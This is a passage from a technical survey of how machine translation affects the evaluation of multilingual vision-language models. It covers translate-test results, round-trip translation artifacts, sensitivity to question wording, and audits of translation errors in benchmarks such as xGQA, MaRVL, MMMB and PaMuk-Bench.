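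The translator's quality can also change the same model's score. *TAPO*, a 2026 study of text-only mathematics problems, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on three English translations of the same problems. The model did only marginally better with its own translations than with the untranslated problems, but it gained much more from reference translations or those by a stronger Gemini model.

### Where the questions started

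Artetxe and colleagues suggest that translated text is easier to translate than original text, and this probably applies to xGQA. Its German questions are often easy for Google Translate to put back into English, because a question like "Is it red or blue?" became "Ist es rot oder blau?" almost word for word. The result is likely to be close to the original GQA question, which is the kind the model trained on. Questions written by German speakers might contain idioms or names with no neat English equivalent, and they would not follow GQA's templates in any language.

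MaRVL's descriptions were written directly in each target language. A Swahili speaker, for example, looked at four pairs of pictures and wrote a sentence in Swahili, and the machine translation for translate-test was usually that sentence's first English version. If translating text back into its source language inflates translate-test scores, the gap that remains after translation should be larger on MaRVL than on xGQA.

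The best score fell by 7.7 points on MaRVL and 5.2 on xGQA. Each of the nine models also lost more on MaRVL (5.7 to 9.2 points) than on xGQA (4.9 to 6.0). The difference is larger still after allowing for chance. On MaRVL, where guessing gets 50%, the best score fell from 21.9 points above chance to 14.2, a loss of about a third. On xGQA, the loss was about a seventh, measured from the 17.8% that pictures alone can give.

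But the two sets differ in too many other ways for this to be good evidence about translation. The tasks are different, and the English MaRVL score comes from NLVR2, so even with perfect translation the models would be evaluated on a different test from the English one. Only Chinese and Indonesian are in both sets, and Google Translate may have been worse at Swahili and Tamil than at German and Portuguese.

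MaRVL's pictures are probably the biggest problem for the models. They show things from the native speakers' surroundings. Even with human translations of the Mandarin descriptions, Liu and colleagues' models scored about 10 points below their usual English level. This gap is larger than the 7.7-point gap that remained after machine translation in IGLUE, though the figures cover different languages. Unfamiliar pictures and concepts could therefore explain the whole MaRVL gap.

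The retrieval scores also fit poorly with the idea that a text's original language determines the gap. Most captions in xFlickr&CO are native descriptions of the pictures, written without an English text, yet translate-test left a gap of only 3.4 points. The gap was 3.6 points on XVNLI, whose statements were first written in English. Captions written directly from pictures may be easy to translate.

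A clean test would use one task and one set of pictures. Human translators would translate half of the questions from English into German, and German speakers would write the other half. Google Translate would then translate all of them into English. If the model did worse on the questions written in German, and people found both halves equally hard, the difference would show how much the starting language matters. IGLUE has no such pair of question sets. A separate approach is to train the English model on round-trip translations so that its training data includes translated wording.

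### Scores since 2025

Newer models write their answers and have usually trained on many languages. Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested 15 of them in *Centurio* on xGQA, MaRVL and MaXM, among other sets. MaXM is a VQA test from 2023 with about 2,000 questions in seven languages and pictures from regions where people speak each language. Six of the models show the range of results. "Other" is the average over languages other than English.

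| Model | xGQA English | xGQA other | MaRVL English | MaRVL other | MaXM English | MaXM other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangea | 64.6 | 60.4 | 75.8 | 70.5 | 61.4 | 55.0 |
| Centurio Qwen | 60.6 | 54.8 | 89.6 | 81.7 | 60.1 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 62.5 | 49.3 | 69.8 | 60.2 | 54.7 | 31.2 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 63.4 | 32.0 | 83.0 | 63.3 | 45.6 | 38.2 |
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 65.2 | 38.0 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 43.6 | 17.9 |
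| Pixtral 12B | 59.9 | 3.8 | 67.7 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 43.4 |

Pangea scores 60.4% on xGQA in languages other than English, which is higher than the best English score in IGLUE. This is 4.2 points below its English score, a smaller drop than the 5.2-point gap with translate-test in 2022. The models' English scores on xGQA are all within about 5 points of each other, but their scores in other languages range from 3.8% to 60.4%. Phi 3.5 Vision has the best English score but scores 27 points lower in other languages.

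Some of the low scores probably reflect the form of the answers. Pixtral scores 3.8% on xGQA, far below what a model can get from the pictures alone, but does reasonably well on MaRVL and MaXM, so it may be giving correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejects.

These scores are not zero-shot in IGLUE's sense and are closer to translate-train. For Centurio, Geigle and colleagues machine-translated about half of the English training data, excluding material such as text-heavy images, into 99 other languages. Pangea's developers also used machine-translated data. The English MaRVL scores also need care because MaRVL has no items originally written in English, so these scores must come from another dataset or from translations.

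Developers have since turned to other tests. *TowerVision* (Viveiros, Fernandes et al., 2025) used ALM-Bench, a VQA test about culture, rather than any of these three sets in its main comparisons. The larger TowerVision model scored 83.6% in English and 85.2% across all languages. MaXM is still in use, for instance in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026).

*MInfoVisQA* (2026) reports scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on questions about information-rich images. GPT-6-Astra was the most accurate of 25 models, with 81.9% overall. Gemini-3.8-Flash and Kimi-K3 both averaged about 80.4% when the image, question and answer were in the same language, but the gap between their best and worst languages was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi. In Telugu, Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%. Averages like those in the tables above don't show such differences.

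### Does translating into English still help?

Translating first helps when a model loses more accuracy without translation than with it. UC2 lost 25.8 points without translation and 5.0 with it. A model like Pangea, which loses 4.2 points on xGQA without translation, would gain nothing from a translator that loses 5 points. Translators have also improved since 2022, so the comparison has to be repeated for each model and language.

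Asking VLMs to translate questions themselves has helped little. *Language-Specific Layer Matters* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on MMBench and MMMB, two VQA sets that GPT-4 had translated from English into five languages. Each model translated the question into English and then answered it. Averaged over the five languages, scores changed by between −2.9 and +0.9 points. When the models were only told to think in English, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost more than 11 points on MMMB. The questions were originally in English, so translating them back should have been fairly easy. Fan and colleagues attribute the results to the models' poor translations.

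Separate translators can still give large gains to models that are weak in a language. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a text-only study, machine-translating claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5% for Romanian and from 24.7% to 64.2% for Greek. A Qwen model, which did better than Llama on the untranslated claims, gained 8.4 points for Romanian and 4.2 for Greek. Even with translation, Llama's Romanian accuracy was about 30 points below its 80% in English. For VLMs, *Multilingual VLM Training* (2025) adapted an English model to French and found that translating its inputs and outputs was still a strong method when native training data are scarce.

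Translation can hurt performance on questions about local matters. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), another text-only study, used GPT-4o to translate the questions into English. Most models did better on general knowledge after translation, but they generally did better on language-specific questions in the original language. For example, a translator may replace the name of a local dish with a description, but the model may need the name to find the fact.

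The clearest recent result for VLMs is also evidence against translation. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,548 Vietnamese questions with diagrams, maps or traffic scenes, mostly from school and driving exams. Translating the Vietnamese into English lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average. This is the opposite of IGLUE's result, which could be because the questions had no English source or because the stronger models in the study could already read Vietnamese well.

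## Controlled experiments on translated wording

A controlled experiment on wording changes the phrasing of a question but keeps its meaning, the picture and the correct answer the same. Researchers usually produce the new phrasing by round-trip translation, in which a machine translates the English text into another language and then back into English. The model reads English in both versions, so its command of other languages does not contribute to any change in score.

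### Word overlap in text-only tests

The idea came from text-only tests. In 2020, Artetxe and colleagues worked mainly with XNLI, an entailment test in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses among the same three labels as in XVNLI. Professional translators had put the original English items into 14 other languages, translating premises and hypotheses independently.

Suppose the premise is "The boys are playing soccer outside" and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside". The premise entails the hypothesis and contains all four of its words. Models tend to predict entailment when two sentences share many words. Two German translators working separately might write "Die Jungen spielen draußen Fußball" and "Die Jungs sind im Freien". Both translations are correct and the label still holds, but the sentences now share only the word "Die". Translate-test can reduce the overlap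 again, because a machine translates each German sentence back into English separately.

A third of XNLI items have the label "entailment". XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on the original English items, predicted that label for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of those in other languages. Artetxe and colleagues then adjusted each model's label scores until its predictions matched the true proportions. This alone raised the translate-test accuracy of RoBERTa, an English-only model, from 77.7% to 80.6%. The adjustment did not change what RoBERTa had learned about language, so those 2.9 points of its cross-lingual gap came from a bias in how it assigned labels.

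The researchers also trained models on translated text. They machine-translated the English training sentences into Finnish and back, one at a time, which reduced the word overlap in the training data as well. RoBERTa's translate-test average rose to 82.3%, and its English accuracy stayed at about 91%. On machine-translated English, XLM-R scored 77.9% after training on the original English and 80.5% after training on machine-translated Finnish, so for this test, translated training text was more useful than training text in the same language as the test. On XNLI's final test set, the best versions beat earlier results by 4.3 points for translate-test and 2.8 for zero-shot transfer.

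Artetxe and colleagues tested whether translated training data helped simply by adding variety. They had native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish. On these originals, XLM-R scored 81.0% after ordinary training and between 80.8% and 81.4% after four kinds of translated training. On English translations of the same items, training on round-trip translations raised RoBERTa's score by up to 1.8 points. The benefit therefore depended on the test text being a translation.

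Training on translated data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6% on English items designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap, but lowered its accuracy on antonyms from 72.9% to 56.6%. Artetxe and colleagues advise benchmark builders to write items separately in each language, or to write them in a language other than English and translate them into the other languages, including English. Builders who start from English should at least translate whole documents rather than separate sentences.

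In a 2023 follow-up, Artetxe and colleagues tried round-trip training on six text-only tasks and improved translate-test scores on five of them, including a gain of 5.3 points on XNLI. They also found that adapting the translation system to the task's data raised XNLI accuracy by 0.9 points when the system translated sentence by sentence, and by 3.9 points when it translated the premise and hypothesis together. The larger gain is what one would expect if translating the premise and hypothesis separately had reduced the overlap between them.

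### Round-trip questions on xGQA

A VQA item pairs one sentence with a picture, so translation cannot disturb the overlap between two sentences. The same is true of XVNLI, where a photograph replaces the premise. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) describes experiments on whether translated wording still matters when the text is paired with an image.

The researchers used 14 models. The main experiment used 12 of them: the nine from IGLUE and three newer English models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and FLAVA. They trained each model twice, once on GQA's 943,000 English training questions and once on the same questions after the NLLB translation system had translated them into German and back. The main test was translate-test on xGQA, using the Google translations released by Bugliarello and colleagues. The researchers also tested the models on the original English test questions after round-trip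 translation. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 models.

| Test questions | Trained on original English | Trained on round-trip English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 56.91 | 55.13 | −1.78 |
| Round-trip English | 50.37 | 52.81 | +2.44 |
| Seven languages, machine-translated into English | 51.82 | 53.14 | +1.32 |

Models scored higher when the training and test questions had the same kind of wording. In translate-test, round-trip training helped most in Russian (2.4 points), Chinese (2.2) and Korean (1.9), the languages with the lowest scores without it. Portuguese, which already had one of the highest scores, gained 0.1 points.

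The researchers repeated the training three times with different random seeds, and all 12 models improved when their scores were averaged across seeds. The gain across the seven languages was about 1.5 points, based on the individual models' scores. The summary row lists 52.13% for the retrained models, but the 12 scores above it average 53.2%.

The cross-lingual gap fell by 3.1 points, from 5.1 to 2.0, but this overstates the improvement because 1.8 of those points came from a lower English score and only 1.3 from higher scores in the other languages.

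### What the 6.5-point drop implies

Round-trip translation of the English test questions cut accuracy from 56.91% to 50.37%. The models, pictures and expected answers stayed the same, and the questions were in English before and after. This 6.5-point loss is larger than the 5.1-point gap between English and the seven other languages under translate-test. Translation alone can therefore produce a gap as large as one a reader might attribute to a model's weak German.

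The 6.5 points include errors that changed the meaning as well as harmless rewording. Artetxe and colleagues proposed a way of separating the two in their 2023 study. A model trained and tested on round-trip text is used to the style, so whatever it still loses they attribute to lost information. What it gains over a model trained on original text they attribute to the change of style. They divide both figures by two because a round trip consists of two translations. Applied to the averages above, the method gives:

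information lost per translation = (56.91 − 52.81) / 2 = 2.05 points

change of style per translation = (52.81 − 50.37) / 2 = 1.22 points

By this estimate, one machine translation lowers the score by about 3.3 points, and translation artifacts account for a little over a third of that drop. A machine-translated German test set might then show a gap of about 3 points for a model that is equally good in both languages. This rough figure applies only to one translator, one language and questions of eight or nine words. The division by two assumes that both translations lower the score equally.

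The split is also uncertain. Some of the round-trip training questions must have lost their meaning and no longer matched their answers, so the model trained on them may be worse, which would inflate the estimate of lost information. Systematic errors lower the estimate. If the translator always turns "bat" into "racket", a model trained on its output can learn that "racket" means a bat. The method would then count a translation error as a difference in style.

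### Which questions lost accuracy

Two native speakers annotated translation errors in 200 questions from the Korean translate-test set. The researchers chose questions that the model UC2 had answered correctly in the original English but incorrectly in translation, and whose translations it answered correctly after round-trip training. More than 60% of the questions had no crucial error, and most of these were paraphrases of the English. In a similar example, the model LXMERT was asked whether all the animals in a picture were the same species. It answered correctly when the question used GQA's wording but incorrectly when it used a correct translation of the Korean wording.

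Harmless rewording probably accounts for less than 60% of all translate-test losses. The 60% figure covers only questions that retraining had fixed, and retraining is much more likely to fix a loss caused by style than one caused by a change in meaning.

A second analysis covered all seven languages. The researchers trained a classifier to tell original GQA questions from round-trip versions, and it was 87% accurate. They used it to sort the translated test questions into a "human-like" half and a "machine-like" half. VL-BERT, one of the English-only models, scored 53.56% on the human-like half and 48.60% on the machine-like half, though the machine-like questions may have been harder for other reasons. Retraining on round-trip questions added 3.4 points on the machine-like half and only 0.3 on the human-like half. This effect is easier to interpret because it compares scores on the same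 questions.

The machine-like questions also had slightly less varied vocabulary, with an average of 92.5% distinct words per question, compared with 95.1% in the human-like half. This difference seems too small to explain much of the 5-point gap in accuracy.

### Translators, pivot languages and two remedies

The size of the effect depended on the translation system. The researchers translated the xGQA questions into English with four systems of different quality. For each system, they tested models trained on the original questions and models trained on text that the same system had translated into another language and back. The table also gives each system's German-to-English BLEU score, which measures how closely its output matches human translations.

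| Translator | BLEU | Trained on original English | Trained on the same translator's round trips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 30.8 | 45.64 | 48.85 | 3.21 |
| M2M large | 33.7 | 47.79 | 50.43 | 2.64 |
| NLLB small | 39.3 | 49.53 | 51.39 | 1.86 |
| NLLB large | 43.0 | 50.62 | 52.52 | 1.90 |

With Google Translate, the models trained on original English scored 51.92%, 6.3 points more than with the weakest system. Two teams testing the same models on the same Bengali or Korean questions could report results that far apart because they used different translators. Round-trip training helped more with the weaker systems. But models trained on round trips by the weakest system scored 51.25% on Google's translations, slightly less than models trained on the original questions.

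The pivot, the language in the middle of the round trip, also mattered. For five of the seven languages, including Portuguese, translate-test scores were highest when the pivot was the language of the test. For Bengali, the German pivot was ahead by only 0.01 points, so Chinese was the only clear exception. Models trained on round trips through Chinese averaged 48.9%, while every other pivot gave between 51.9% and 52.7%. They did worse even on the Chinese questions, so the translations through Chinese were probably bad enough to make the training data worse.

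To avoid the loss in English accuracy, the researchers tried two remedies. MERGE trains on the original and round-trip questions together. TAG does the same but puts a marker before each translated question in both training and testing. MERGE averaged 53.86% on translate-test and 56.52% on original English, and TAG averaged 53.73% and 56.67%. Compared with ordinary training, MERGE gained 2.0 points in the seven languages and lost 0.4 in English. A developer who plans to run translate-test can use either remedy, but neither corrects benchmark scores that others have already published.

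### How much of this is about translation

The researchers call GQA's original questions human-written, but they come from templates. A model trained on 943,000 such questions may have trouble with any other phrasing, even phrasing that people find more natural. A round trip might turn "What color is the apple on the table, red or green?" into "What is the color of the apple on the table: red or green?" The classifier that looked for human-like questions may have learned to recognize the templates instead. If so, part of the 6.5-point drop comes from leaving the templates and would also appear if English speakers reworded the questions. The experiments did not include this obvious control.

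The researchers also tested the same models on yes-or-no questions from MaXM, which do not come from GQA, so the results depend less on GQA's templates. Round-trip training raised translate-test scores in every language except Romanian. But each language had only 52 to 82 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than a percentage point.

The other result comes from captions that BLIP-2 wrote in English and a machine translated into six languages. They averaged 0.26 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to reference captions, when the references were captions that people had written in those languages. When the researchers translated these references into English and back, the same output scored 0.375. A system that writes in English and translates the result can therefore score higher if the reference texts have also been through a translator.

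The effect on xGQA is also small compared with the 25.8 points UC2 lost in IGLUE when tested directly in other languages. Translation artifacts do not explain most of that gap. They matter more for newer models, whose gaps are often only a few points.

Most models in the experiment were classifiers from 2019 to 2023, which pick from GQA's answer list. LLaMA-Adapter-V2, which is built on a large language model, behaved like them after fine-tuning, and round-trip training raised its translate-test average from 48.3% to 49.7%.

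The researchers also asked GPT-4V 300 yes-or-no questions per language without fine-tuning it. It averaged 63.4% on the questions in the seven languages and 58.3% on Google's English translations of them. These figures are a weak basis for comparing languages, because GPT-4V scored only 60.7% on the original English questions and any reply other than yes or no counted as wrong.

### Do current models still react to wording?

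Newer VLMs can still change their answers when a question is rephrased or translated, although training on many styles of text should make them less sensitive to wording. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs. For each question, a language model wrote 10 English rephrasings and translations into 11 languages. The VLM gave the same answer to every rephrasing for 67% of the questions and the same answer in every language for 61%.

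These two figures are close, although the criterion is strict, since a single different answer out of ten or eleven makes a question unstable. They suggest that many of the answers that change between languages would also change between two English wordings. A researcher who finds that a model answers a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Korean should therefore try a few English paraphrases before attributing the error to the model's Korean. Some of the instability must come from bad rephrasings or translations, because a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote them all.

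Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers without changing its average score. For example, if a model answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a new wording makes 75 right answers wrong and 75 wrong answers right, 150 answers have changed but the score is still 80%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found this pattern with questions about microscope slides. Paraphrasing changed between 8% and 23% of the answers of four systems, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. One of the systems, SlideChat, did almost as well without the slide as with it, so results on these questions may be a poor guide to models that do use the image.

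Sensitivity to wording varies between models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight ways of asking for an object's color, such as "What color is the car?" and "Can you tell me the color of the car?" On average, three models gave the same answer as they did to the basic wording 93.9% of the time. The much larger Qwen2-VL-72B was about as consistent, but InternVL-26B gave the same answer only 80% of the time.

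Larger changes to a question can lower average accuracy. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) added modifiers to questions with a single correct answer, and accuracy usually fell, by 4.8% for Claude and 13.3% for LLaVA. *Tinted Frames* (2026) recast open questions from GQA as yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V failed on more than 15% of those they had answered correctly in open form. That figure counts only answers that went from right to wrong, so it is not the net loss in accuracy. A good translation changes a question less than either of these treatments does.

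The wording of the instructions can affect scores more than the wording of the question. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL scored between 25.8% and 86.8% on TextVQA, a test about text in photographs, depending on the instructions. The lowest scores came from instructions that led the model to write long replies, which the scoring program rejected. A machine-translated instruction could have the same effect in one language but not in another.

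The most direct evidence on translation for strong VLMs comes from VMMU, the Vietnamese benchmark on which translating into English lowered scores. Dang and colleagues had native speakers check the translated questions and the translated text in the images, and corrected the 6.2% of image translations that were wrong. Gross translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain the average loss of 2.5 points. The translated subset had only 210 questions, so the loss is about five questions per model. The drop could come from unfamiliar English wording or from Vietnamese terms with no exact English equivalent.

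### When machine translations score higher

In the experiments so far, translated wording mostly lowered scores, but recent text-only studies that compare human and machine translations of the same items find no such loss. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 models 25 questions from PISA, the international school test, in 43 languages, using both the official human translation and a Google translation of each question. The Claude models averaged 92.3% on the human translations and 92.8% on Google's, and GPT-5.1 averaged 89.5% and 90.1%. The models did almost perfectly on the easy questions, so only the harder ones could have shown a difference.

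In a larger comparison, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on the same items from XNLI and Belebele, a reading test, in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a new translation by a large language model (LLM). The models scored higher on the LLM's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On XNLI they averaged 91.2% in English, 87.1% with the LLM's translations and 81.2% with the human ones, so the cross-lingual gap was 4.1 points with the LLM's translations and 10.0 with the human ones.

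Du and colleagues suggest that LLM translations stay close to the English source, which makes them easier for models than text that a person wrote or translated. They conclude that LLM-translated test sets understate the gap. The 2020 experiments of Artetxe and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the human figure, because XNLI's human translators handled premises and hypotheses separately, which reduced the overlap that models rely on. The 10-point gap on human translations may therefore be too large, and the 4.1-point gap on LLM translations too small. XNLI and Belebele are text-only, but the same explanation could apply to VQA, because an LLM translating the questions could also keep the English word order and vocabulary that a VLM knows best.

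The wording of the answers can have a similar effect. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained some language models on English text and others on a Spanish machine translation of it, so that both groups had seen the same facts. On a science test that Claude had translated into Spanish, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and the smallest Spanish one 66.3%. The test program picked the answer option with the highest probability under the model, which penalizes a model that would have phrased the answer differently. When the models wrote the answers themselves, both scored about 33%.

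The researchers then trained another small English model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back. Rewording only the correct options raised this model's accuracy on the science test, as it had for the English and Spanish models. Scoring every option by its most probable paraphrase reduced the gaps between models trained on the same content to less than a point. Multiple-choice VQA tests that score each option by the probability of its given wording could also be sensitive to translation, since a translator chooses the wording of every option.

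## Machine-translated test sets and audits of their errors

Translation can change a score even when every translated sentence is correct, and errors can change it further. The number of errors left in a test set depends on how the translations are checked. Since 2024, checks on multilingual VLM tests have ranged from two groups of professional translators per language to an automatic score with a cut-off.

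### MMBench and MMMB

Model developers often report scores on multilingual MMBench and on MMMB, the Massive Multilingual Multimodal Benchmark. Both come from *Parrot* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which presents a VLM of that name. MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, already existed in English and Chinese, and Sun and colleagues added Portuguese, Arabic, Turkish and Russian. For MMMB, they chose questions from three English tests and produced 2,000 questions in each of the six languages. They avoided questions about computer code, which stay mostly in English even when translated. They also tried to avoid questions that can be answered without the image, such as one that shows a map of the United States and asks for its capital.

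GPT-4 translated each question and then checked its own translation. Three professional translators per language revised the result independently, and a second group voted for the best of the three versions. All three translators started from the same GPT-4 draft, so if it contained a plausible but wrong word and they all left it in, the voters had no correct version to choose. The description of the process includes no error rate and no information on whether the translators saw the pictures.

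MMMB's scoring increases the effect of translation errors. To limit lucky guesses, each picture comes with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. If 5% of the translated questions were wrong and the errors fell at random, 9.75% of the pairs would contain at least one wrong question.

Later accounts leave out the human checking. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the report on the InternVL 2.5 models, describes multilingual MMBench only as an extension made with GPT-4 translation. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, the developers of the LFM2 models used GPT-4.1-mini to make their own translations of tests including MMBench and MMMB. Their "MMMB" scores therefore come from a different translation than the one that Sun and colleagues' translators corrected,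 so differences between the two sets of scores may reflect the translations as well as the models.

### Acceptance rates and automatic filters

*Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues, 2026) presents MEVBench, a collection of five popular English tests machine-translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Gemini 3 Flash translated MMBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated AI2D, a test about scientific diagrams, and GPT-4.1-mini translated ScienceQA, MME and POPE. If a model's cross-lingual gap is wider on ScienceQA than on MMBench, the difference in translators could be part of the reason.

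The translations in MEVBench had an average acceptance rate of 96.9%. POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a picture, reached 100% in all four languages. Italian had the lowest rates, 86% on ScienceQA and 88% on both AI2D and MMBench. The table has no sample sizes, but all 28 rates are even numbers, which would fit a sample of 50 items per test and language. If so, a rate of 100% is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% in the full set.

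These acceptance rates predict the scores poorly. One of Baiamonte and colleagues' models, built on Qwen3-4B, scored 77.4% on ScienceQA in English, 76.3% in French, 75.6% in Italian, 75.1% in German and 73.7% in Spanish. The acceptance rate was 100% for the Spanish translations and 86% for the Italian ones, yet the drop from the English score was about twice as large in Spanish as in Italian. Either most of the rejected translations were still good enough to answer, or other causes affected the scores more.

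*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) relies more on automatic checks. Its benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, tests VLMs that act as judges. The model sees an image, usually with a question, and picks the better of two answers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers from English into 24 languages, all in a single reply to reduce the number of requests. LaBSE then scored how closely each translation matched the original in meaning, and CometKiwi estimated its quality without a human reference. If the scores were below 0.75, a person translated the text back into English to inspect it. Gemini retranslated the translations found to be bad, and the team dropped any that still scored below 0.75.

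A filter like this catches garbled or incomplete sentences, but it can miss a fluent sentence that uses one word in the wrong sense. Such a sentence may score well above 0.75, so nobody reviews it. Dropping items also changes the test. The dropped items are likely to be the hardest to translate, and if an item is dropped in Kazakh but kept in French, the two sets are no longer parallel.

The strongest judge's scores suggest that few translations in MM-JudgeBench are useless. GPT-5 picked the better answer in 81.7% of the English pairs and 80.6% of the Kazakh ones. If its Kazakh is as good as its English and it has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right, whenever a translation is ruined, each ruined pair lowers its expected number of correct choices by 0.317. The 1.1-point drop then corresponds to about 3.5% of the pairs. The share is smaller if GPT-5's Kazakh is weaker than its English.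 However, many of the answers in this test are long descriptions, and a judge can often choose correctly despite a wrong word. A wrong word is more likely to matter in a short question about a picture.

### PaMuk-Bench's vote among translators

PaMuk-Bench, the seven-language benchmark of November 2026, skips human review where at least three of six machine translations are identical. Gheorghe and colleagues began with 10,200 English prompts, of which 10,000 are captions from COCO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the Romanian versions, and three Romanian speakers split the drafts between them and corrected them. DeepL, Google Translate and Claude then produced the six translations of each prompt into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi and Italian, three from English and three from Romanian.

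For "A man riding a wave", the French candidates might include "Un homme surfant sur une vague" three times, "Un homme qui surfe sur une vague" twice and "Un homme chevauchant une vague" once. The first has three votes, so it goes into the benchmark. If it had only two, a French speaker would review the prompt. Voting decided about 19% of all translations, and the manual work took an estimated 640 hours.

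The team set the threshold at three because this was the lowest number at which the accepted translations always matched a human translator's in the French trial. The trial had 200 prompts, but only those that passed the vote could count as evidence. In the full French set, 29% of the prompts passed. If the rate was similar in the trial, about 58 prompts passed, and finding no mismatches among 58 is compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 5%. At that rate, nearly 600 of all 11,695 accepted translations would be mismatches. French is also a favorable case because it is closely related to Romanian, one of the two source languages. The team did not repeat the calibration for Arabic or Hindi, which are not closely related to Romanian.

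A later check covered the other languages. The team added 100 machine-accepted prompts per language to the reviewers' queue and compared the reviewers' versions with the machine's. Similarity was between 0.989 and 1.000, on a scale where unrelated prompts average 0.28. However, the reviewers' tool normally showed them a machine draft, and reviewers tend to leave a decent draft alone, so high similarity is weaker evidence than if they had translated from scratch.

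The share of unreviewed machine text is 29% in Italian and French, 27% in Danish, 19% in Arabic, 9% in Hindi and zero in Romanian. If machine wording is easier or harder for models than human wording, the difference in shares alone could slightly shift a comparison between Italian and Romanian.

Retrieval results suggest that the translations kept most of the meaning. Gheorghe and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank of a version of CLIP with a multilingual text encoder. This metric is 1 if the first relevant image is always at the top of the list and 0.5 if it is always second. The model scored 0.552 in English and averaged 0.400 in the other six languages. Fine-tuning on the translated prompts raised that average to 0.535. Training cannot restore information that a translation has lost, so the losses were probably modest. The comparison favors the translations a little, because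 the English score comes from a model without this fine-tuning.

### Translating without the picture

A translator that works without the picture can pick the wrong sense of a word, as with "Fledermaus" for a baseball bat. Such an error may affect only some items and some languages. For example, a test item might ask "Is there a mouse in the image?" about a photograph of a desk with a computer mouse on it, with "yes" as the expected answer. The question still works in French, German and Spanish, because "souris", "Maus" and "ratón" can each mean the animal or the device. Italian uses "topo" for the animal and "mouse" for the device. If the translator writes "C'è un topo nell'immagine?", a model that understands the Italian perfectly will answer "no" and be marked wrong.

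If a photograph contains neither kind of mouse, the answer to the mistranslated question is still "no", so the score is unaffected. The error lowers the score only when the expected answer is "yes", and only in Italian. Someone reading the results would see that the model overlooks objects when asked in Italian, and would probably attribute this to the model's poor Italian.

Reviewers who see only the text cannot catch this error, because "C'è un topo nell'immagine?" is a correct translation of the English sentence. LaBSE and CometKiwi also score only the text. The perfect acceptance rates for POPE, which consists of questions like this one, are therefore reassuring only if the reviewers saw the photographs.

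An obvious remedy is to give the translator the picture. Villa-Cueva, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CaMMT*, using VLMs as translators. They began with CoMMuTe, an existing set of English sentences that each contain an ambiguous word, such as "mole", which may refer to an animal or a mark on the skin. Each sentence is paired with two pictures that call for different translations. A translator that sees only the sentence cannot tell which meaning is intended, and if it gives the same translation both times, it must be wrong for one of the pictures. The table shows each translator's BLEU scores without and with the picture.

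| Translator | English to German | English to French | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.6 → 49.9 | 43.1 → 55.2 | 26.8 → 32.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.1 → 44.9 | 41.7 → 49.6 | 23.2 → 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 32.8 → 37.0 | 33.1 → 41.7 | 21.4 → 24.1 |

All three models improved in all three languages, by between 2.7 and 12.1 points. But CoMMuTe consists entirely of ambiguous sentences, so these gains are much larger than a test builder should expect. Villa-Cueva and colleagues also built a more ordinary set of 5,817 captions about scenes from 23 regions, with parallel versions in English and the regional language. When five models translated these captions from English, the direction test builders need, the picture hardly changed the automatic scores. On chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a human translation, Gemini's score rose from 60.3 to 61.0,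 and the other four models' scores changed by between −0.1 and +0.5.

Automatic scores may miss the errors that matter most in VQA, because one wrong noun in a ten-word caption changes only a few characters. Native speakers noticed more when they compared translations made with and without the picture. For translation from English, they preferred the version made with the picture in 42 of 63 combinations of model and region. When they cited the handling of an ambiguous word as their reason, they chose the version with the picture 239 times and the text-only version 170 times. The team also found that an unrelated picture made translations worse in most cases. Because pictures don't always help, a builder who gives them to the translator still needs someone to check the result.

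To produce training data for VLMs, Baiamonte and colleagues had a model rewrite English captions in other languages with the picture in view. They allowed it to use the picture only to verify or disambiguate the text. In one case it corrected the company name on a worker's shirt, which the English caption had garbled. But when the model answered questions from the pictures, about 40% of its answers to counting questions contained wrong numbers, and people had to correct them.

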